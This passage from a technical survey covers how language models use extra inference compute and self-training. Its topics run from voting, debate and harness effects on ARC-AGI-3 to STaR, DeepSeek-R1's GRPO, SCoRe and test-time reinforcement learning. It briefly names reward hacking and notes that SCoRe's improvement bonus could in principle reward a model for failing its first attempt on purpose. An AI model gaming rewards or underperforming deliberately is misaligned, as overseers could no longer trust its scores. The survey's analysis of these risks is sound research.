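The chains lacked variety. With earlier solutions in the context, the models reasoned less and copied more. In one chain, Qwen3-14B had to count certain triples of numbers and give the last three digits of the total, which were 735. Its seventh solution wrongly assumed that sums of cubes spread evenly over all remainders and arrived at 147. Its eighth repeated the argument almost word for word and reached the same answer. For every model tested, similarity scores showed that solutions within a chain resembled one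 another more than independent solutions did.

Gu and colleagues got the chains to catch up for two of three models by supplying error messages from every test, including the hidden ones used for grading. Few users have such tests. The comparison also matches the number of solutions, not tokens. Later solutions in a chain contained much less reasoning, so part of the gap may reflect less computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead fixed the total amount of computation and found that the effect of using it serially or in parallel varied by benchmark.

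### Debate, mixtures and the plain vote

Some methods combine the two by letting parallel attempts influence each other. In debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In a mixture of agents, several copies write answers, the next layer of copies reads them all and writes new ones, and a final copy merges the results.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 configurations of voting, self-refinement, debate and mixtures. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Chen and colleagues cite the result as a reason for caution about gains from these methods.

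| Method, at its best setting | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 64.3% |
| Vote over 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate, 4 copies and 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents, 5 copies and 4 layers | 71.4% |

The peak gain of 7.1 points took about 20 times the computation of a single answer. About five times the computation was enough for most of that gain, and a mixture of three copies in two layers reached 70.1 per cent. Self-refinement scored below the single answer throughout. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, and the top score is the best of many settings tried on the same questions. The results are convincing evidence of a gain over a single answer, but less convincing evidence of how the three methods rank.

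Accuracy improved mainly on questions that the model sometimes got wrong. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the model solved them in 20 attempts. With 15 to 20 times the computation, average accuracy rose from 94.4 to 96.6 per cent on easy questions, from 53.0 to 61.5 on medium ones, and from 8.4 to 17.4 on hard ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that extra computation helps most when a model has middling skill, because a weak model mostly repeats its failures and a strong one has little left to fix. These results don't quite fit that argument, because accuracy rose slightly more on hard questions than on medium ones. Changing the model made a larger difference than adding computation. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored below 53 per cent in every configuration, well below what the larger model scored with one plain answer.

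Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, questions whether the exchange between copies of a model adds anything beyond the extra sampling. He re-examined nine published studies and found that many systems that beat a single answer lost their lead when compared with a vote. The clearest case is a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues with 14 pairings of model and test. Single answers averaged 67.0 per cent, five-way debate averaged 71.5, and a vote over the same five copies' first answers, taken before they had read each other's, averaged 74.7.

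In his own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions over three rounds. Their accuracy was 1.5 points below that of voting at the same number of tokens, well within the margin of error. A mixture of agents was 7.2 points below, which is harder to attribute to chance. All five copies ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent samples. Voting relies on the answers being independent, and they stop being independent once the copies read each other's answers. If the fix rate f and the break rate b are constant, average accuracy in a debate moves towards f/(f + b), as it does in self-refinement.

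This makes the plain vote the baseline that a more elaborate method has to beat. It does not overturn Wunderlich and colleagues' result, which used a much larger model, and six of the nine re-examined studies began as sceptical audits.

### Longer reasoning within one answer

A model can also spend more tokens on a single attempt, writing down intermediate results and building on them. Asking a model to think longer often doesn't make it use more tokens. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked Llama 3.1 8B to do so, it used 1,120 tokens on average, compared with 1,172 for an ordinary answer. Reasoning models behave differently, and many have a setting that controls how much they reason.

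The context limit caps the length of a model's reasoning, and a model that reaches the cap before it finishes may return no answer. Longer reasoning can also stop helping before that point. Gu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which further lengthening either did not improve answers or made them worse, which is one reason to use the remaining computation for separate samples.

Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show the gain from longer reasoning and how much that gain depends on the surrounding software, or harness. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, ran the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for six levels of reasoning effort and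 two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, although using no reasoning scored higher than using a little. The highest setting was also the cheapest, probably because more reasoning before each move prevented wasted moves later. On the Provider Adapter harness, effort made almost no difference.

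### One set of weights, two scores

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, were published on the same day for the same model on the same games, but at different effort settings. The rows of the table therefore give a cleaner comparison. At high effort, changing only the harness raised the score from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent.

The harnesses differ in what the model has in its context when it chooses its next move. The Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes the model decides to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using earlier work.

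OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra suggest the same effect.

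The improvement came from a better context, not from more computation. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved on both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. Every user benefits for as long as the operator keeps the harness.

The Standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Both scores are useful, but a comparison over time has to use only one of them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9 per cent score in its summary of results, and news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, acknowledged that TNW's own coverage had made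 this mistake. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

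## Training on graded attempts: STaR, DeepSeek-R1 and SCoRe

Repeated sampling often produces a correct answer that nobody can identify without an answer key. For training, developers can choose questions whose answers they know. They let the model attempt each question, grade the attempts, and change the weights to make the correct attempts more likely. After training, the model answers new questions without a key.

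### STaR: keep the attempts that worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described an early version of this loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions, and about ten examples with the reasoning written out. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes out its reasoning and an answer to every question, with the ten examples in its context.
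2. The software keeps the attempts that end in the known answer and discards the rest.
3. For each failed question, the model tries again with the right answer marked as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the software keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept. The result is the current model for the next round.

The rounds continue until scores stop rising. Each round starts training from the original weights to avoid overfitting, or fitting the training examples so closely that the model does worse on new questions. An improved model therefore affects the next round only through the better training data it produces.

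Without the hints, the loop would stall, because the model learns nothing from questions it fails. The model can more easily find reasoning that leads to an answer when it is given the answer. It then learns to write the same reasoning without the hint. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model without extra context is trained to match its own predictions made with extra context. Wu and colleagues did something similar with the stick problem, using an earlier draft as the extra context.

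Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 36.6 per cent with worked examples in its context and 60.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8 per cent without hints and 72.5 per cent with them. The higher score was about the same as the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was 30 times larger. On GSM8K, STaR raised the score from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent. Current models score far higher, but improving a language model by training it on its own reasoning was new in 2022.

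GPT-J could already produce many of these solutions, since the training data came from its own attempts. Training made similar reasoning more likely in a single attempt, including on questions without graded attempts.

The filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that reaches the right one. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature to collect more solutions, more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, and the trained models were worse. The model also has to get some answers right at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

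Others soon adopted the method, and *Generative Reward Models* (2024) lists four such works. Steps 2 and 4 are now usually called rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning.

### From a filter to a reward

STaR is close to reinforcement learning. Suppose an attempt y, including its reasoning, earns a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gradient of the average reward J on a question x is

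∇J = E[ r · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where E is the average over the model's attempts. Wrong attempts have r = 0 and drop out, just as they do in STaR's filter. The rest push the weights towards repeating what worked.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a method that learns from wrong answers as well. Their employer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, released the model openly, and the paper later appeared in *Nature*. The method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and the software gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

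A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, and GRPO doesn't provide hints when every answer is wrong.

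The trainer then maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Raising the probability of good answers and lowering that of bad ones increases the total. Once ρ_i passes a limit in the favoured direction, the clip removes the incentive to move it further. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, with D_KL measuring the distance between the two distributions. Guo and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps, so the model could still move a long way in total.

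The rewards came from fixed rules. The software checked mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and checked programs by running tests. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning between special markers. Guo and colleagues avoided a learned reward model for these tasks because of reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task.

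### DeepSeek-R1: better answers that are also longer

Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained only to continue text. They then trained it with GRPO alone and called the result R1-Zero. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million graded attempts.

The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, although the rewards did not depend on length. The model began to check its steps, go back and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Its answers most likely grew longer because longer attempts were right more often and so had higher advantages. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

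The model may already have learned some of this checking from its original training data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in that data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test for this influence, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. After this training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions.

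Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 62.3 points, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and a majority vote over 16 samples added another 8.8 points, bringing it to 86.7 per cent. But the gain from voting depends on the weights that produce the samples, as other models' results on the same competition show.

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Gain from voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
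| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, trained on R1's answers | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, trained on R1's answers | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 86.7% | 8.8 |

Each vote used 64 samples, except R1-Zero's. GPT-4o was wrong too often for voting to help much, and R1-Zero had less room to improve. The models in between gained the most, because their most common answer was often right but they did not give it reliably.

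The 62.3-point gain comes from both the updated weights and the extra computation the trained model uses per answer. On 366 competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8 per cent, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. A vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 but hardly improved the score, so extra tokens were not enough without weights that could use them. However, GPT-4o and R1 differ in much more than this training, so the comparison cannot measure how much of R1-Zero's gain would remain if its answers had to stay short.

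R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, Guo and colleagues started again from the base model. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, ran a round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, or 86.7 per cent with a vote. At least one of 64 samples was correct on 90.0 per cent of the questions (pass@64), so the vote missed about one question that the samples covered. Brown and colleagues found a far larger gap with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. R1 scored 75 per cent on the 2025 competition, whose questions were new.

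Distillation, which trains a model on answers from another model called the teacher, worked better than reinforcement learning for smaller models. Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024. A model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's solutions reached 72.6 per cent.

### SCoRe: training a model to revise

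Training a model to give better first answers does not necessarily make it better at revising them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained one model by rewarding only single answers. It got 61.8 per cent of MATH problems right on its first attempt, but accuracy fell to 59.4 per cent when they asked it to look for a mistake and correct it. Their method, SCoRe, updates the weights so that a second attempt improves on the first.

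The SCoRe experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500 test problems from MATH. When asked to revise its answer, the model was told that there might be an error, but not whether there was one. Training, however, used the known answers.

Kumar and colleagues first tried two versions of fine-tuning. In one, they collected the model's two-attempt transcripts, kept those in which it had corrected a wrong answer, and fine-tuned on them as in STaR. In the other, they paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, as though the model had corrected itself. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. In the table, "fixed" and "spoiled" are shares of all problems.

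| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial pairs, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
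| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections had no examples of correct answers that should be left unchanged, and it kept changing correct answers to wrong ones. Adding such examples reduced these errors but also made the model less likely to change any answer. In one case, revision no longer affected the results.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift. The training data contains the original model's mistakes, but the fine-tuned model makes different ones. During training, it got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's attempts but worse at correcting its own. The second cause, which they call behaviour collapse, is that a model can succeed on the training questions by producing a good first answer and repeating it, without learning to revise. Reinforcement learning avoids distribution shift because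 it uses the model's current attempts, but it does not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues tried standard reinforcement learning, the model's first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them did not widen.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second attempt, y₂, and penalises the model if its first attempts move away from those of the original model:

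maximise E[ r(y₂) − β₂ D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) ]

With the first attempt held in place, the model can earn more only by revising better. Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them:

bonus = α (r₂ − r₁)

With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1, the lowest total. Whenever α is above 1, a mistake followed by a correction earns more than two right answers, so a model could in principle learn to fail on purpose the first time. There is no sign of that on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent.

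Most of the gain came from the model spoiling fewer of its right answers. Before training, it corrected about 10 per cent of its wrong answers (the fix rate, f) and spoiled 30 per cent of its right ones (the break rate, b). After SCoRe, the fix rate was 14.5 per cent and the break rate 2.3 per cent. The break-even accuracy, f/(f + b), rose from about 24 to 86 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a gain of 15.6 points in self-correction, because revision lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points and raises SCoRe's by 4.4. A user could have avoided the original loss by not asking for a revision. SCoRe's second attempt scores 11.8 points higher than the original model's first, with 7.4 points coming from a better first attempt and 4.4 from revising it. It scores 2.6 points higher than the model trained on single answers, which needs only one attempt.

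Revision helped more with code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming problems, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval. The trained model solved 52.4 per cent of the problems on its first attempt and 64.6 per cent on its second, with no test results to go on. Before this training, the model improved from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent between attempts.

Voting also worked better with the trained model when combined with revision. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, voting over independent samples added 7.4 points, while drawing 16 samples, revising each once and then voting added 10.5. Gu and colleagues found that independent samples beat chains of attempts, but they did not train their models to revise. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one revision, so further revisions may help less.

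SCoRe's improvement is thus partly in the weights, which now encode the ability to revise, and partly in the context, since the model still needs a second attempt to correct an answer.

### New ability, or better odds?

Training on graded attempts can raise pass@1 by making correct answers more frequent on problems the model already solved occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. The training might also help the model solve problems that it practically never solved before. Either benefits someone who reads a single answer, but sharpening stops helping once the model reliably gives the best answers it could already find.

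*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute over whether training with checkable rewards extends what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that such training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, so the base model does better when both models get enough samples. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the rate to 90 per cent on 70 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 30. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 63 per cent, but with 24 or more samples per problem, the base model solves more of the problems on average. Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to a loss of variety in the trained model's answers. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged training does extend what a model can solve.

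GRPO gives the sharpening view some support, since a question whose sampled answers are all wrong contributes nothing to training. Guo and colleagues say that the base model can generate plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning can pick out and strengthen the good ones. Their early runs with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful gains on AIME. Some researchers go further and argue that this training cannot produce anything outside the base model's range, which is too strong if taken literally, because a language model gives every token some probability above zero. But an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear among 16 attempts.

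Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability, because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. A lower pass@k after training may therefore reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than a lost ability.

Repeated training can also gradually extend the range of problems a model can solve. In Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, GPT-J initially got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit additions right, and almost none with longer numbers. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5 per cent right on numbers of one to five digits. That run used hints, but without them the model still progressed in stages, learning each length after it had mastered the one before. A few samples from the original model would have suggested that long additions were out of reach. Addition is an unusually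 favourable case, though, because the same procedure works at every length.

### What an untrained model can appear to learn

Xu and colleagues examined which individual problems a model gains and loses the ability to solve through training. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA for three rounds of 256 problems and drew 128 samples per test problem. An untrained copy given the same tests also appeared to change.

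The untrained model seemed to lose nine of 200 MATH problems and gain six between two runs with one answer per problem at temperature zero. Most of this came from servers processing requests in batches, which can change the output even at temperature zero. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the share of problems whose result changed fell from 8 to 2 per cent. Success rates estimated from 128 samples were much steadier, with one problem lost and none gained.

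By a common measure of new ability, a problem is newly reached if the original model failed in every sample and the trained model succeeded at least once. When the untrained model was compared with itself, it "newly reached" 7 of 25 AIME problems, solving each only once, by luck. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 200, it has a 53 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the average rate of newly reached problems was 17.6 per cent. Self-training produced rates between 16.7 and 36.4 per cent, within the range that the untrained model produced by chance. Requiring two successes reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them.

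Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 samples per problem, and tested statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen. Applying this test to the untrained model, they found no improvements in any of eleven trials. They then compared several ways of obtaining training data on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The last column covers the 22 problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 samples. Multiple figures come from runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

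| Training data or reward | Change in accuracy, points | Rarely solved problems improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own answers that match the majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers that match the known answer (STaR) | +1.8 | 2 |
| Majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 |
| Right answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

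The teacher helped with rarely solved problems, while self-training hardly did. The teacher's improvement on those problems was greater than its larger overall gain would predict. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, the teacher improved five across its three runs and the majority vote improved two, but that difference could easily be chance.

These results favour sharpening, but only for short training. Three rounds came to about 270 steps on a small set of added weights, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues' claim is about prolonged training, which this experiment did not test. The experiment also used only one family of models. The lessons about measurement apply more widely, because without an untrained control researchers cannot tell how many of a model's new successes are luck.

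Other errors can make training look worse than it is. The model that learned from gpt-oss-120b also picked up its long-winded style. Under a fixed length limit, the share of its answers that were cut off rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent, so the most effective method appeared to do the most damage. Self-training also appeared to lower the model's refusal rate by ten points in a test with ten harmful requests, but a larger test with 50 did not confirm the drop.

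Results also vary between runs. On a set of 175 mathematics problems, majority-vote training with one seed lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained. With two other seeds, it lost 1.53 and 1.33, so a single run could have made the method look either beneficial or harmful. STaR gained more problems than it lost in all three of its runs.

### Collapse and forgetting

Self-training can also harm a model, and Chen and colleagues list three ways this happens. In model collapse, training on its own output degrades the model over successive rounds. In diversity collapse, the model's answers become too similar. In a self-confirming loop, the model accepts its own mistakes as correct and trains on them. They report that self-training works where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and deteriorates where it cannot.

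A model's methods can become less varied even if it trains only on attempts with correct final answers. Suppose 2 per cent of its attempts use an unusual but valid method. A batch of 16 attempts has a 72 per cent chance of not including that method, and training on such a batch strengthens only the other methods. The unusual method then becomes even rarer in the next round.

Collapse can also be sudden. When Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward in their AIME experiment, the model began repeating itself endlessly within three updates on all three seeds. In one run, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent. Over the same period, the majority vote on the training questions became more accurate, from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent, and more nearly unanimous. Anyone who monitored only the reward would have thought that training was going well. The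 setup lacked the clip that GRPO uses to limit updates, and the same reward worked on another set of problems, where the model gained 19 and lost 9. The collapse therefore shows the danger of monitoring only the reward more than it shows a flaw in reinforcement learning.

Forgetting is harder to notice because average scores can rise at the same time. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,163 mathematics problems that the model could solve some of the time. STaR raised average accuracy on them by 5.6 points, but the model no longer reliably solved 106 problems that it had solved before. The model lost 88 problems after majority-vote training and about eight by chance without any training. More than half of the losses involved a larger drop in success rate than any change in the untrained model. These figures overstate how much the model would forget across ordinary questions, because Xu and colleagues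 chose problems near the limit of its ability, where losses are easiest to see.

Training a model on one kind of task can also make it worse at another. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, DeepSeek's base model scored 58.6 per cent and R1-Zero scored 46.6. R1-Zero was rewarded for right answers and a fixed format, but not for following instructions in general. R1, whose training included other kinds of task and rewards for helpfulness, scored 83.3.

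## Training on the test questions themselves: TTRL and TT-RSI

STaR, SCoRe and DeepSeek's training of R1 relied on questions with known answers, and developers run such methods before release. Test-time training instead updates the model on the questions it has to answer, usually without an answer key. An operator can discard the updated weights after each question, keep them, or use them as memory while the model reads one text.

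### Weights that last for one question

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, worked mainly on ARC, a set of visual puzzles and a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the model has to apply that rule to a new grid. Because the pairs include their answers, they can serve as training data. The software hides the second grid of one pair, shows the model the other pairs, and trains it to predict the hidden grid. It repeats this for each pair, in different orders and with the grids flipped, rotated or recoloured, which yields up to 250 training examples from one puzzle. Training changes only a LoRA file, and each puzzle starts with a new file and the original weights.

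A Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, solved 18.3 per cent of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. With separate training for each puzzle, it solved 47.1 per cent. The second result also used a vote over flipped and rotated versions of each puzzle, so the extra training doesn't account for the whole gain. Combined with a system that writes programs, the method solved about 62 per cent, close to the human average of 60.2. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 82.8 per cent of the same puzzles.

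Akyürek and colleagues also tried sharing one LoRA file across all the puzzles, which solved seven fewer puzzles in a sample of 80. Sharing helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. They suggest that training on one ARC puzzle interferes with another because the puzzles look alike but follow different rules. The verbal tasks may benefit because they state their instructions and some involve related skills. Keeping updated weights for the next question can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the questions are related.

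Most questions come without worked examples, so in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own. The model had to pick the right software tool for a request and call it correctly. Unless it scored one candidate tool well above the next best, it wrote a similar request with an answer, and the software trained a LoRA file on that single example. The model then answered the real request, and the software restored the original weights. Across four test sets, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 54.7 to 60.1 per cent. A vote over five answers from the original model scored 58.1 per cent.

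On SealTool, one of the four sets, putting a generated example in the context raised accuracy from 66.4 to 68.4 per cent, while training on the same kind of example raised it to 72.4. The system trained separately for 190 of the 294 questions and discarded the updated weights each time. Conventional fine-tuning on about 13,000 examples reached 70.2 per cent. It needed far more data, but it is done only once and every later question benefits. In both systems, the weights change while the model works on a question, but the next user gets the original model.

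### Fast weights as a memory for one text

Akyürek and colleagues point out that the name "test-time training" also covers a different design. As the model reads, it continually updates a small part of itself, its fast weights, to store what it has read. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapted existing models to work this way.

A language model consists of many stacked blocks. Part of each block looks back over earlier tokens, and another part processes every token separately and ends in a matrix W. Feng and colleagues let W change in some of the blocks. The software cuts the text into chunks of, for example, 1,024 tokens. The model processes a chunk with the current W, and then the software updates the matrix:

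W ← W + η Σ v_t z_tᵀ

Here z_t is the list of numbers that enters the matrix W at token t, and v_t is a target that represents the tokens just after it. Suppose a long document gives a person's name followed by a room number, and the name appears again 50,000 tokens later. The input z at the second mention resembles the earlier z_t, so Wz contains an extra amount of v_t, which makes the room number more likely to come next. The software resets W at the end of the document.

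They tested this on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks in long texts, with a Qwen3 model of four billion weights. The score rose from 74.3 to 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens, and from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, where the model can easily look back over the whole text, it fell from 96.6 to 96.1. Both versions first went through about 35 billion tokens of further training, because the model has to learn to use the changing matrix. This changes the deployed model once, as ordinary training does. The updates made while reading are more like context, since they help with one text and do not carry over to the next.

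### TTRL: the majority answer as the reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, kept the weights from question to question. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, uses a vote in place of the missing answer key. For each test question, the model writes 64 answers, and the software takes the most frequent one as the label ŷ. The reward is

r_i = 1 if answer i equals ŷ, and 0 otherwise

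The rest of the training is ordinary GRPO on 32 of the 64 answers. The model goes through the whole test many times (80 for AIME 2024), and the software takes a new vote on each pass. Each table cell gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training on that test's questions. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
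| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion weights | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These models had trained on the test questions themselves, so their scores are not comparable with those of models that had not. Even so, the gains in mathematics are surprisingly large for training without any answers. After training, the smallest model's single answers on AMC scored more than 20 points higher than its majority vote had before training, which looks like a natural limit. The model could pass that limit because the labels improve during training. What it learns on one question helps with others,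 where a right answer may then get more votes than a wrong one and become the new label. On MATH-500, training on votes did almost as well as training on the true answers.

Part of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the smallest model got 25.9 per cent right before training. Its answers averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2 per cent were right. The model gained 45 points on this level but 17 on the hardest, and Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to its lack of relevant knowledge. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards. A rise in accuracy after TTRL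 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes.

Reports differ on how much TTRL helps models that already reason at length. Zuo and colleagues found gains of roughly ten points for two such models. Wu and colleagues ran TTRL on Qwen3 models with long reasoning, and average accuracy over five competitions rose by 2.3 points for the model with four billion weights and by 1.2 points for the one with eight billion. The two groups used different tests and settings, and Wu and colleagues were running a rival's method.

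Zuo and colleagues classify test-time training as a branch of test-time scaling because it uses computation at test time. But TTRL produces a new checkpoint, which an operator can deploy to people who never asked any of the test questions.

### How a wrong majority takes hold

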